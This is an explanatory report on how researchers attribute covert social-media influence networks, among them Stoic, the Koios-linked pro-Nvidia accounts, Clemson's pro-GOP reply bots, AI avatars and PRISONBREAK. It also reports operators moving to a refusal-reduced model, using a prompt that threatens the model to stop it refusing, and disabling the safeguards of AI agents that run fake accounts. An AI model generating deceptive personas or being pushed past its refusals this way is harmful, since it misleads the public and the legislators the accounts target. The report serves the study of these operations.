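Meta was still publishing cases after it dropped its US fact-checking programme in January 2025. Its report on the first quarter of that year described networks from China, Iran and Romania. In 2026 the only disclosure required of all three companies is the transparency report that the EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms publish every six months. These reports count moderation decisions by type and do not identify who ran a particular network.

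### How outsiders found the Stoic network

Shortly after the war in Gaza began in October 2023, accounts posing as Americans began replying to US politicians with pro-Israel comments. FakeReporter (2024), an Israeli watchdog group that tracks disinformation, found hundreds of these accounts on X and Facebook between November 2023 and February 2024. They mainly targeted members of Congress, especially Black members. FakeReporter thought the aim was to persuade legislators that Americans broadly supported Israel's conduct.

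In early February, Marc Owen Jones, an academic who studies disinformation, published his own findings that the accounts used stolen profile pictures and that most were created on the same date. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research group, then examined the accounts attacking the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. In March it described a related network aimed at Canada. According to CyberScoop's *Israeli influence operation highlights global disinformation industry*, that network had more than 160 accounts promoting United Citizens for Canada, which posed as a group of worried residents and spread false claims that Muslims were imposing religious law. The group's Instagram page dated from 2019 but had changed its username at least five times, as happens when an operator reuses an old account for a new purpose.

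The operators handled their personas carelessly. JNS's *J’lem pans ‘NYT’ story accusing it of covert campaign to influence Congress* repeats a New York Times example in which accounts presented as Black men posted about being middle-aged Jewish women. Someone had probably matched ready-made comments to the wrong profiles.

The researchers found all this using only public information. Shared creation dates, stolen faces and repeated wording made it very likely that a single operator ran the accounts. But the same signs would have appeared whether that operator was a ministry, a party, a wealthy donor or a few enthusiasts with some software.

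### Meta and OpenAI name the firm

At the end of May 2024, Meta and OpenAI published reports identifying the operator as Stoic, a little-known political marketing firm in Tel Aviv that advertised AI tools and "content creation and distribution". Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 11 pages, one group and 32 Instagram accounts, which it said had reached few real people. It also banned Stoic and sent the firm a letter demanding that it stop. OpenAI found that Stoic had used its models to write articles and comments, which the fake accounts then posted.

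Meta told CyberScoop that it had relied on "a combination of technical and behavioral indicators" but would not go into detail, in case other operators learned how to avoid detection. The accounts had connected through North American proxies, relay computers that made them appear to log in from the United States and Canada.

Meta sees who logs in to the accounts that post, while OpenAI sees which customer asked for the text. The two companies may have shared information, so their findings may not be fully independent, but it would be surprising if both had mistakenly implicated the same small firm.

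FakeReporter then found evidence that did not depend on trusting either company. It identified five websites linked to the campaign, including one that rated American universities as "safe" or "unsafe" for Jewish students. According to Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza*, the sites shared one IP address, which is fairly weak evidence because hosting companies often put unrelated sites at the same address. The researchers also found the sites' source code on a public platform for programmers. It mentioned "stoico", the name in the firm's web address, and a user whose name resembled that of a Stoic co-founder. FakeReporter published this a week after Meta named the firm, so it may have known what to look for, but anyone could read the code. Stoic almost certainly ran the network (high confidence).

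### The ministry and the $2 million

The sponsor became public on 5 June 2024, when the New York Times, citing four unnamed current or former officials and documents about the operation, reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign. According to the officials, the ministry allocated about $2 million and hired Stoic (The Straits Times, *Israel behind influence op targeting US lawmakers over Gaza*, 2024). Arab News notes that the documents also recorded the budget and the hiring. The leading targets included Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, and Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia.

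A ministry spokesman told JNS that the ministry "does not engage in disinformation campaigns" and that claims of a connection with Stoic had no foundation. The minister, Amichai Chikli, also denied the story and accused FakeReporter of slandering Israel and its soldiers. Stoic did not answer reporters. Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, called for an Israeli investigation.

The ministry denied any link to the firm, so differing definitions of disinformation can't explain the conflict. Either the officials and the documents were wrong or the ministry was. Four officials could share a grudge against a minister, but they would also have needed matching documents. The ministry very probably paid the firm (fairly high confidence). A contract or a bank record would have been better evidence, and the ministry could have strengthened its denial by opening its accounts to an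 investigator.

Neither Meta nor OpenAI had named the ministry the week before. They had used their logs to trace the operation to an office in Tel Aviv, but the people who made the agreement with the client had no need to use Facebook or ChatGPT. David Agranovich, who was responsible for disrupting such threats at Meta, told CyberScoop that hired firms make sophisticated methods widely available "while hiding the client who's behind them".

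### Similar accounts on X

Meta could remove Stoic from Facebook and Instagram but not from X, where the New York Times reported that the campaign was still running. Later in 2024, DFRLab described two more groups on X, each with more than fifty accounts.

DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests*, published in December, has stronger evidence of a link to Stoic. The accounts it describes blamed Qatar for that spring's protests at American universities. At least twelve promoted the site that rated campuses, and three linked to another Stoic site, which any real supporter could have done. But the accounts also liked and replied to posts from The Human Fellowship, another Stoic-linked project, whose X account had two followers and had posted four times. Hardly anyone could have found that account by chance.

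Forty-three of the accounts last posted on 28 May. DFRLab says this was a few days after Meta and OpenAI exposed the network, but the companies published their findings on 29 and 30 May, so the accounts stopped just before the exposure. Meta may have banned Stoic or sent its letter before publishing, and the firm may then have shut down its work elsewhere. X could also have suspended a batch of accounts that day. DFRLab concluded only that the networks might be connected and that it was difficult to be certain, partly because X had suspended most of the earlier accounts.

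The campaign achieved very little. Its most popular hashtag, #QatarBuysAmerica, got 289 mentions in two months.

Stoic's involvement in the other group is an open question. DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (a sockpuppet is a fake account) describes profiles that dated from 2016 and had apparently never posted until 21 January 2024, when two of them started within four minutes of each other. At least 35 accounts seemed to have AI-generated faces, and on four of them the operator had forgotten to crop out the image tool's watermark. One post from a supposed Canadian with a stolen photograph had 1.1 million views.

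These accounts often shared graphics from a group calling itself the Israel Digital Army, which had recruited volunteers through an online form. The accounts could have belonged to Stoic, to a competitor with a similar contract or to volunteers who went too far. Any of the three would have produced much the same posts, benefiting the same government.

### The pro-Nvidia accounts

On 10 November 2026, Model Republic exposed a network of more than 400 apparent fake accounts, about the size of Stoic's network on Facebook. It had been posting about Nvidia for a year. The accounts were on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and their supposed owners included day traders, a data scientist, a nurse's aide and an artist who draws in pencil.

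The pro-Nvidia accounts posted mainly about export controls, the US rules on which AI chips companies may sell to China. They opposed the controls, played down chip smuggling and criticised Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Dozens of them replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who argues for tighter limits. They also attacked members of Congress from both parties, often with insults. One account replied "Peabrains" to the House committee on China. Another posted the same accusation of lying under a congresswoman's posts three times in eight minutes, which suggests that somebody was working through a list.

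In early November the Financial Times reported that US intelligence believed Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had an affair with a Chinese spy. Dozens of the accounts defended Huang. Six wrote, in nearly the same words, that Huang had said in May that Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips were not going to China. This similarity is better evidence of a common script than a shared slogan about winning the AI race would be, because few casual readers would remember Huang's statement and fewer would phrase it alike. But people also copy each other's replies, so the case for a single operator depends more on the same accounts appearing together on other subjects over several years.

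One of those subjects was Sudan, where the network backs the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that has been fighting the army since 2023 and that the United States has accused of genocide. A firm that rents the same accounts to several clients is a simpler explanation than a single sponsor with strong views on both chip exports and Sudan, though a single sponsor is possible. Model Republic also thinks the network has served various clients.

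### Koios

Model Republic traced the network to Koios, an Israeli operation that claims to have gone out of business. BGNES's *Netanyahu's associates polish the image of Aleksandar Vucic's regime for a fee*, which summarises an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz, describes Koios's earlier work. The company called itself a fraud prevention firm, and its founders included Eli Ben-Meir, a retired brigadier general who had led research and analysis in Israeli military intelligence. According to Haaretz, it ran about 20 fake profiles, along with news sites and blogs, to answer criticism of client governments such as Serbia's.

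Haaretz got this from documents dating from 2022, some of which had been available online for more than two years. They recorded who had edited what and when. According to them, Perception, a consultancy run by two advisers to Benjamin Netanyahu, wrote the strategy and Koios ran the accounts. Haaretz also reported that Qatar had paid for a similar campaign before the 2022 World Cup through a company belonging to two former Israeli officials, which used a British subsidiary and hired Perception and Koios. The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu aides led PR campaign to boost Qatar’s image* reports that Perception denied the Qatar story and called it "fake news". If Haaretz is right, anyone tracing the money back from Koios would have passed through at least two other companies before reaching Qatar.

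This history makes Koios a plausible operator. The Serbian profiles often shared a creation date and had the same fake followers, and Haaretz found that the firm deleted its accounts and websites when a job was finished. But these habits are weak evidence of who ran the accounts, because Stoic's accounts also shared creation dates, as do accounts from any cheap seller. The documents predate the first posts about Nvidia by three years, so they can't show who ordered those posts.

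Koios's claim to have closed also complicates the attribution, and it may be untrue. Former staff could also have kept the accounts and set up under another name, or a buyer could have acquired them all. In either case, an investigator could correctly trace the accounts' past to Koios but misidentify who runs them now. Based on this history, there is moderate confidence that Koios started the network and low confidence that it still runs it.

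### What X's country labels showed

In November 2025 X began showing on each profile the country where it believes the account is based. Users soon found accounts with American names and patriotic biographies whose labels placed them in Africa, South Asia or eastern Europe. The labels exposed operators who had not hidden where they were connecting from.

X lists about 80% of the pro-Nvidia accounts as American. Model Republic found that for nearly all of these, X also warns that the location "may not be accurate", which suggests that the account connects through a proxy or a VPN, which routes a user's traffic through another computer. If so, an operator in Tel Aviv or anywhere else could get an American label by renting an American connection for a few dollars a month. Stoic's accounts would probably have passed for North American as well.

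The warning doesn't prove deceit, because many people use a VPN for work or privacy, and travel can also affect the label. But some 320 supposedly ordinary Americans have American labels, and almost all of them seem to be hiding their connection, which is an oddly high proportion. A random sample of 320 American users would very likely contain far fewer, and a comparison with one would strengthen the point. The warnings are therefore reasonable evidence that the accounts have something in common, but almost no evidence of which country the operator is in and none of who pays.

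X's logs would be better evidence than the labels, for example if they showed all 400 accounts falling silent during the Israeli weekend. Reddit and Bluesky hold the same kind of data for their parts of the network.

### Nvidia's statement

An Nvidia spokesperson said that the company had recently become aware of the accounts and was trying to identify their source, so far without success. This may well be true, but a company that wanted to distance itself from the accounts would say the same. Model Republic is not neutral either, because its parent organisation campaigns for tighter control of the AI industry.

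Even an honest search could miss a link to the accounts, because large companies hire public relations agencies, which hire subcontractors, and the invoices need not mention accounts. Leading the Future gave this kind of explanation for Acutus. It is also possible that none of Nvidia's suppliers had anything to do with the network. Nvidia could make its statement more convincing by publishing a list of the firms that it and its agencies paid for communications work from November 2025 onwards.

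### Why benefit is not proof of payment

| | Stoic, 2024 | Pro-Nvidia accounts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the accounts | FakeReporter, Jones, DFRLab | Model Republic |
| Operator | Stoic, named by Meta and OpenAI and supported by website code | Traced to Koios, which claims to have closed |
| Who benefits | The Israeli government | Nvidia, others who want to sell or buy its chips, and a side in Sudan's war |
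| Sponsor | The Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, according to officials and documents; it denies this | Unknown |

In the Stoic case, a guess based on who benefited would have been roughly right. But it would not have singled out the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, a less obvious candidate than the foreign ministry or the army, or ruled out a private donor. Only insiders and their documents could establish that the ministry was the sponsor.

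More parties could benefit in the Nvidia case. Nvidia and the White House both had reasons to oppose the chip bill in January, and distributors, shareholders and the Chinese companies that want the chips could also gain. Any of these might pay for friendly comments, or an agency might produce them unasked to show a prospective client what it can do. An opponent of Nvidia could even run the accounts hoping that their discovery would embarrass the company, although a year of posting would be a slow way to do that. Nvidia is still the most natural suspect. As with Model Republic's inquiry into who had hired Urban Legend, that is a reason to examine the company's contracts, but it is not evidence of what they contain.

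The method can fail badly. In the Romanian hashtag campaign, the videos benefited Georgescu, but a party running a candidate against him probably paid for them.

Reasoning from benefit can also be extended indefinitely, because nearly every event benefits someone. IsraelInfo's *Чипы в обмен на кресло* ("Chips in exchange for a chair"), published in December 2026, examines a theory that Israel drove Huang out of Nvidia in November and then had him reinstated in return for 200,000 chips. The theory's supporters had noticed that a promise of chips for Israel came a week after his return.

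Researchers can use benefit more carefully by listing everyone who stands to gain and then eliminating candidates. Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto, studied a network of fake X profiles, which it named PRISONBREAK, that posted against the Iranian government. Israel was an obvious beneficiary. The researchers considered alternative explanations and found that the timing of the posts partly matched Israel's bombing of Iran in June 2025. The timing matters because an outside sympathiser would not have known about the bombing in advance, though one could have reacted within an hour. The researchers judged it most likely that an Israeli government agency, or a subcontractor under its close supervision, ran the profiles, but they could not identify the agency.

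The pro-Nvidia posts provide less evidence about their sponsor, since the accounts mostly reacted to public news. A post that anticipated an unpublished Nvidia announcement would be much stronger evidence. Otherwise the sponsor will probably be identified as the ministry was, through an employee or a document. The House committee on China, which the accounts insulted, could also subpoena companies' records, although an Israeli firm that says it no longer exists would be hard to reach.

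## Three AI persona networks studied from outside

Researchers without a platform's logs or bank records can learn much from what fake accounts post, when they post it and what mistakes they make. In 2024 researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina described a network of Republican bots this way, and in 2026 journalists and academics did the same for hundreds of AI-generated Trump supporters. Neither group could say who was paying for the accounts. Researchers in Toronto used similar evidence to name a probable sponsor for PRISONBREAK, the network that urged Iranians to overthrow their government.

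### The reply bots of 2024

On 7 May 2024, an X account called ConorCordell9 replied to a post by Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, with the words "I'm an AI language model trained by OpenAI". Someone had connected a chatbot to X and was not checking its output. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) identified the account as part of a network of at least 686 accounts that had posted over 130,000 times since January.

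Slips like this led the researchers to many of the accounts. *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*, Collier's story for NBC News, explains that the researchers linked the accounts by comparing metadata, the wording of replies and the people the accounts replied to, because groups of accounts sometimes went after the same target together. NBC asked Kai-Cheng Yang, a Northeastern University researcher who had no part in the study, to check it. Yang supported the findings and noticed that the accounts made up hashtags. One post used #VoteFrankLaRose, which a search of X found in only one other post, from 2018. A human supporter would more likely have picked a tag that other supporters were already using.

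The accounts only replied to other people's posts. They averaged about 24 followers each, most of them apparently fake, so an ordinary post would have reached almost nobody. A reply to a senator, though, could reach the senator's readers. A typical reply got several dozen views, so the 130,000 posts probably got a few million in total. The whole network had collected only 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes by mid-September. Many of the replies were about football, hockey or baseball, presumably to make the accounts look like ordinary people.

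The slips also revealed the software. In June 2024 the network switched from OpenAI's models to Dolphin, a model Eric Hartford had tuned to refuse fewer requests. Some posts ended with a note that the text complied with the user's request. From these notes the researchers worked out parts of the instructions, which were to oppose a World Health Organization treaty on pandemics, take a right-wing perspective, and not mention Israel or gambling. Other posts mentioned saving kittens, a reference to a prompt by Hartford that threatens the model with the death of a kitten each time it refuses. But Hartford had published the prompt on his blog, where anyone could copy it.

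The switch probably also removed a source of evidence. OpenAI, which declined to comment to NBC, should have had records of the customer who used its models that spring. But people can run Dolphin on their own computers, and then no company has records.

### Whom the bots supported

The network took sides in seven races and on two issues. It backed Frank LaRose with over 1,200 posts in Ohio's Republican Senate primary in March, against Bernie Moreno, whom Trump had endorsed. It backed Blake Masters with over 2,800 posts in an Arizona primary for a House seat in July, against Abraham Hamadeh. Moreno and Hamadeh both won. It attacked Democratic Senators Brown, Bob Casey and Jon Tester for short periods in May and June, and Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin for most of the year. It supported Trump for president, mainly from late June, when he debated Biden. It also opposed the pandemic treaty and,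 in three separate periods, supported a North Carolina law requiring voters to show identification.

Linvill and Warren doubted that a foreign government would have chosen these targets. China cares about Taiwan and Russia about aid to Ukraine, but it is hard to see why either would prefer one Arizona Republican to another. The argument is good, but a foreign operator could have taken on some American races as cover or for money.

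They also thought it highly unlikely that a lone enthusiast was responsible, given the number of accounts, the care in their design and the skill involved. This argument is weaker, because the researchers themselves judged the network cheap to run, and the language model wrote the posts. DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) quotes an expert discussing a different network, found that autumn. She noted that nobody seemed to be reading the posts before they went out, and thought the network could "easily be the work of just one person". A person working alone could still be a consultant with clients.

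The network's choice of targets is better evidence that it had a client than its number of accounts. An unpaid Trump supporter is unlikely to have campaigned against Trump's own candidate in Ohio. The network also took up several of its causes for a few weeks at a time, which is consistent with contract work. Either a firm with several customers or a single donor or political group with strong views on all nine subjects would explain this pattern. LaRose and Masters stood to benefit, but nothing links either campaign to the accounts, and outside supporters had the same motive.

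Anyone who infers a client's wishes from the posts also assumes that the operator controls what the model writes. In the pro-Trump network of about 400 X accounts that Alethea described in 2025, some accounts both praised and attacked the television presenter Rachel Maddow. When the Justice Department declined to release a list of Jeffrey Epstein's clients that July, part of the network defended the decision and part began criticizing Trump. Alethea suggests that the models were following the mood of the posts around them. The Clemson network's positions were more consistent, which makes it more likely that someone was choosing them.

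One way to look for the client would have been to search FEC reports for a vendor whose customers had been active in Ohio, Arizona and Wisconsin. But a report can list such work simply as "digital consulting", as in the example of the 500 personas.

X had better records. A few of the accounts had the blue tick that comes with a paid subscription, so someone had given X a means of payment. After NBC asked about the accounts, X removed many of them but did not answer the questions. Nobody with the power to demand the records had much reason to do so. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told Collier that the network was probably legal if it was American. US intelligence agencies generally leave domestic influence campaigns alone. Hamadeh's staff had noticed a stream of hostile replies whenever he posted, but did not know whom to tell.

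Linvill and Warren therefore called a domestic campaign only "possible, if not likely". One operator almost certainly ran the accounts (high confidence), and that operator was probably American (moderate confidence). The sponsor is unknown.

### The pro-Trump avatars of 2026

In 2024, bots used flags, crosses and cartoon frogs as profile pictures. By 2026, an operator could give a persona a moving face and a voice for a few dollars a post. The New York Times' *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* describes videos of a blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court, who all say that anyone who supports Trump has just made a friend. All three videos have the same ungrammatical caption.

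The newspaper began tracking such videos in January 2026 and found at least 304 TikTok accounts posting them. The Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) at Purdue University found another dozen on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and Eric Nelson, an analyst at Alethea, found nine more on YouTube. The total of about 325 accounts is a minimum, since each team counted only what it came across. None of the accounts the newspaper reviewed disclosed that it was AI-generated.

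Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had over 500,000 views, though bots may have inflated the numbers. Trump reposted a video from one account in which a platinum blonde avatar made unfounded claims about California's governor. The avatar had a heavy foreign accent in her first two videos, on 15 January, and an American accent the next day. AFP's *Fervent and fake* (2026) mentions a larger account on Instagram, since suspended, that featured an AI-generated female soldier and had nearly a million followers.

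Many of the accounts are clearly connected. The same characters appear on several accounts, some accounts follow one another, and at least 13 share the same garbled biography. But these links only join accounts into clusters, and The New York Times does not claim that a single operator runs all of them. Several operators may have been behind the avatars.

### Telling the explanations apart

Experts told the newspaper that the avatars could come from a hired content farm, a foreign influence operation, an experiment or something else. Another obvious possibility is a person trying to make money.

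| Explanation | What fits it already | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Private profit | Merchandise links, general praise of Trump, other operators who admit to it | Payout records, or accounts that change their names and start selling |
| Hired content farm | Firms sell avatars in bulk, and political clients have asked for them | A contract, or clusters that switch together to one candidate or bill |
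| Foreign operation | Poor English and a foreign accent | Overlap with accounts that investigators have already tied to a state |
| Experiment | One avatar changed its looks six times in 37 videos | A published study, or matched accounts that differ in one feature at a time |

Private profit is the best-documented motive, because some operators have explained why they created their personas. A 22-year-old medical student in India invented Emily Hart, a pickup-driving, Trump-supporting Instagram influencer. The student, whom KQED calls Sam, told WIRED that he had created her to make money. According to NDTV's *Indian Student Created MAGA "Influencer" With AI, Made Thousands Of Dollars*, he aimed her at older conservative men in the United States. Sam chose her opinions on immigration because they attracted followers, not because a sponsor wanted them.

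*TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es, tracked 550 TikTok accounts that posted AI-made videos of supposed protests connected to 18 countries. The videos had over 89 million views. The operators sold the accounts once they had enough followers, or collected payments from TikTok's own programme for popular creators. Daniel Schiff, co-director of GRAIL, told AFP that many of the political avatars used politics as a means to commercial goals. One avatar directed its followers to a website selling Trump-themed artwork for up to $500.

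A shared script does not rule out this explanation. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, describes a business in which "ghost creators" reach millions of viewers with nearly identical videos attacking Democrats. If the attacks bring in viewers, the business has reason to reuse a script that works even without a political client.

There is a market for hired avatars. Zuhair Lakhani, whose company Doublespeed runs large numbers of synthetic influencers for advertisers, said Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had all approached it. He said the company had turned them down but that others accepted such contracts. His statement makes a political client possible but does not link one to these accounts. The Republican National Committee said it was not involved, but its denial does not cover campaigns, super PACs or donors.

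The evidence for a foreign operation is mostly bad English, which could come from either a student earning pocket money or a state propaganda office. Two other investigations offer examples of better evidence. Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, reports that Graphika identified accounts by their history. Four accounts that had earlier belonged to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China campaign, were now promoting Trump-supporting personas, and another seemed to replace an account that X had removed.

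In *Stolen Faces*, Steel (2026) examined 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that made real influencers appear to deliver AI-written scripts about Canada's trade war with the United States. The accounts' posting and registration times did not fit North American hours, their activity fell during the night in East and Southeast Asia, and some had Chinese-language settings. The operators were almost certainly outside North America, but their purpose was still unknown. Steel found no visible way for them to make money, though they might have been planning to sell the accounts.

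An avatar that changes from brown eyes to blue and from brunette to blonde looks like a test of what viewers prefer, but advertisers routinely run such tests, and so would anyone trying to gain followers.

TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and reported "zero indication of covert influence operations". It called the operators spammers seeking engagement and began removing the accounts. Its finding deserves some weight because TikTok can see logins and payouts, but nobody outside the company can check it. TikTok's logs also might not show who hired a content farm, just as Meta's did not show who hired Stoic.

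Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI, thought the large number of videos seemed designed to give "a false sense of a majority opinion". The videos may well have that effect, but someone paid by the view would also post as many as possible. Their content is more informative than their number. The bots Clemson studied intervened in individual primaries, whereas the avatars mostly praised Trump and the United States in general terms, which would help anyone who wants conservative followers but serves no particular client. Private profit is the most likely motive for most of the avatars (moderate confidence).

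Even then, political actors could end up with the accounts, since operators sell them. Graphika also found an account with more than 200,000 followers that presents itself as a blog about Philippine culture but now publishes pro-China material and divisive posts about the United States. The firm could not tell whether someone had hijacked or bought the account.

### PRISONBREAK

Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want A Revolution* (2025), by Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, began with a tip from Darren Linvill, who had led the Clemson study. His team had noticed 37 Persian-language X accounts that posted at the same hours, through the same software, and with identical strings of hashtags. Citizen Lab expanded the list to more than 50 accounts.

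The evidence that one team ran these accounts is strong. About half had registered with addresses at the same email domain. X partly masks these addresses, but the domain's visible letter and length do not match any common email service. Nearly all the accounts were created in 2023 (Citizen Lab writes that all of them were, but its own list includes one from February 2025), yet 99.5% of their posts came after the start of 2025. Thirty of 53 profile pictures hid the face partly or completely. Citizen Lab expressed high confidence that the network was coordinated and fake.

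Part of the evidence for this is that at least 75% of the posts came from X's desktop version, which anyone can check in the data X sends to a browser. Most people use X on their phones, so this suggests staff working at desks, but it doesn't show where they work.

The posting hours give a little more evidence about location. Activity rose at about 6 a.m. UTC, which is 9 a.m. in Israel in summer, and fell after 3 p.m. UTC, or 6 p.m. in Israel. Citizen Lab reads this as a working day somewhere in the Middle East. An office in Turkey, Iraq or Moscow would keep similar hours, and so would anyone who wanted to reach Iranians while they were awake. Software can also post on a schedule. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026), which tests whether such schedules reveal operations, warns that ordinary institutions keep similar schedules.

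The evidence on the network Alethea studied had the same weakness. The accounts posted mainly from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. Eastern time and rarely on weekends, which looks like an American office schedule. But they only replied to other people's posts, often within 15 minutes, so their hours partly followed those of the journalists and influencers they were answering. That doesn't explain the quiet weekends as well, because news accounts also post on Saturdays, but Alethea still did not name an operator.

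Citizen Lab counted PRISONBREAK's posts by hour of the day. A count by day of the week might have been more useful, since Saturday is a working day in Iran and a day off in Israel. But Saudi Arabia has the same weekend as Israel and the same clock time in summer, so a lack of posts on Saturdays would have narrowed the list of possible countries without identifying one.

### The strike on Evin Prison

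The case for a link to Israel depends mainly on events on 23 June 2025, the day before a ceasefire ended the 12-day war between Israel and Iran. That day, Israeli aircraft bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Times below are local to Tehran.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes began, according to Human Rights Watch |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account mentioned an explosion at the prison |
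| 12:05 | Another account posted an AI-made video of a strike on the entrance |
| 12:06 | Someone outside the network posted the first real video of the aftermath that Citizen Lab could find on X |
| 12:18 | The strikes ended |
| 12:36 | The network began calling on people to go to the prison and free the inmates |

News organisations republished the AI-made video as genuine before BBC Persian identified it as a fake. Within an hour of the last strike, the network had also posted a second, professionally edited video combining AI imagery with apparently real footage of guards abusing prisoners. Fittarelli and colleagues concluded that the operators had known about the attack in advance and prepared for it.

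The order of events supports them. The fake video came out before any real one they could find, so the operators were not copying footage already on X. The fake also showed the right place. A photograph in CyberScoop's *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran* (2025) shows the ruins of the main entrance. For three days the network had been urging Iranians to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at 8 p.m., so the call to storm the prison fitted an existing campaign.

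There are reasons to doubt that the network knew about the attack in advance. The video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and AI tools can make a short clip much faster than that. The entrance is an obvious thing to show, so the network might have guessed it. A team that knew the timetable could have posted at 11:17, but the network's first known mention of the attack came 35 minutes later. It may have waited to hide what it knew. Citizen Lab accepts that a professional group could conceivably have made the content quickly and without notice, but considers this much less likely. The second video would have been harder to improvise, because someone had to find, cut and combine the footage, although an hour and a half might be enough for a practised editor.

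On this evidence, advance knowledge is more likely than not. But this is an inference from the posting times, and the rest of the attribution relies heavily on it.

### The alternatives Citizen Lab considered

Citizen Lab considered whether the Israeli government, the US government or some other government was responsible. It used a method from intelligence work called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list the evidence and mark whether each item fits each explanation. The aim is to find evidence against an explanation, since an item that fits all of them doesn't help analysts choose between them.

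All ten of Citizen Lab's items of evidence fitted Israel as the culprit. For the United States, three fitted, one did not and six were ambiguous. For another government, three fitted, five did not and two were ambiguous. Citizen Lab rated the likelihood as high for Israel, medium-high for the United States and low for another government. These ratings make more sense as a ranking of how well each explanation fits than as probabilities, because Israel and the United States cannot both be likely culprits unless they worked together.

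The ten items are also not all independent. Prior knowledge of Israeli military action and the synchronised timing of the posts are listed separately, but the timing is the main evidence for the prior knowledge. Two other items, the skilled use of AI and of Persian, fit all three governments equally well.

Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted the fake video about an hour after the network did and never retracted it. But journalists believed the video too, and a minister would probably have welcomed it whoever made it.

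Another is the network's apparent cooperation with TelAviv_Tehran, an X account with an openly AI-generated reporter that promotes friendship between Israelis and Iranians. Citizen Lab could see 83 accounts that reposted one of TelAviv_Tehran's posts. Of these, 70 looked like accounts that sell engagement, and all 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK. The two may simply have bought from the same seller. Stronger evidence is that TelAviv_Tehran posted its own AI-made video of the prison burning four minutes after PRISONBREAK's. Citizen Lab had medium confidence that the two were coordinating.

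The evidence for ruling out the United States as the sponsor is fairly thin. Citizen Lab notes that US officials apparently did not know beforehand of Israel's attack on Hamas officials in Qatar that September. That is weak evidence about June, when American aircraft bombed Iran the day before the prison strike. The working hours are stronger evidence, since 6 a.m. UTC is 2 a.m. in Washington, although an American agency could have had staff or a contractor in the Middle East.

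Citizen Lab scored only explanations that involve a government, but Iranian exiles who want to bring down the regime could also have run PRISONBREAK. They would know Persian, and some of them openly support Israel. The network posted in X communities for such people, including one with 6,700 members called the Iranian Youth Union. A wealthy exile could have hired a professional team. Most of the ten items fit this explanation reasonably well, and the main evidence against it is again the timing. If the operators knew about the strike in advance, exiles could be responsible only if someone in Israel had told them. That would still be a form of state involvement, but further down Healey's scale than an order.

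According to Dawn's *Israel funded campaigns pushing for return of monarchy in Iran*, Haaretz and TheMarker investigated Israeli-funded campaigns that used fake Persian-speaking personas to promote Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah. This makes an Israeli campaign more plausible here because it suggests that Israel was paying for such work, though not necessarily for these accounts. The Israeli embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to CyberScoop, and X had not responded to Citizen Lab's list of accounts when the report came out.

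An Israeli government body, or a contractor working for one, probably ran PRISONBREAK (moderate confidence). Nobody has publicly identified the agency, any contractor, or any payment.

### Why only PRISONBREAK led to a probable sponsor

Linvill worked on both the Clemson study and PRISONBREAK, and both investigations relied on what outsiders can see on X, so the researchers' skill and access don't explain the difference.

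Very few people knew in advance that Israel would bomb a prison, which helped Citizen Lab narrow down who ran the network it studied. The operator seemed to have prepared for the bombing, so it had to be close to someone who knew. The bots Clemson studied responded to primaries, debates and other publicly scheduled events, so their timing didn't offer a similar clue.

The Iran case also had fewer suspects. Not many organisations have the means and the desire to start an uprising there, even if Citizen Lab left out the exiles, while thousands of donors, committees and consultants might want to help a Republican Senate candidate.

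The answers also differ in precision. "The Israeli government or a contractor" covers many ministries, military units and companies, but it counts as naming a sponsor because the state can answer for all of them. Linvill and Warren's conclusion about the Clemson network was roughly "someone in Republican politics", and no single body can answer for everyone that covers. With the avatars, researchers could not even assume that anyone wanted to influence voters. If no one did, there may be no sponsor to find, only people like Sam who had noticed what conservative men would click on.

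## Agent-run accounts: what they cost and what traces they leave

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to operate other software. It can open a social media account, pick a post to answer and write the reply without a person directing each step. On 18 September 2026 the New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had recently run covert political accounts this way. The article, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), relied on security researchers and unnamed US officials.

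### What the agents did

The operators started with Chinese open-weights models and in most cases switched off the safeguards. Hundreds of agents then opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, posted about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages. The officials said it was one of the first times agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. People who knew of the campaigns described them as crude.

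People still chose the subject, prepared the model and paid for the computers, and in at least one case they also bought the accounts. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, said it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents running on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), the company said only about 1,000 worked. A US official said instead that IntelEye's agents created thousands of accounts themselves. The company's version is more specific, and admitting to buying accounts doesn't flatter it, so the claim that agents handled "every stage" is probably an overstatement for this campaign.

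### Who ran the accounts

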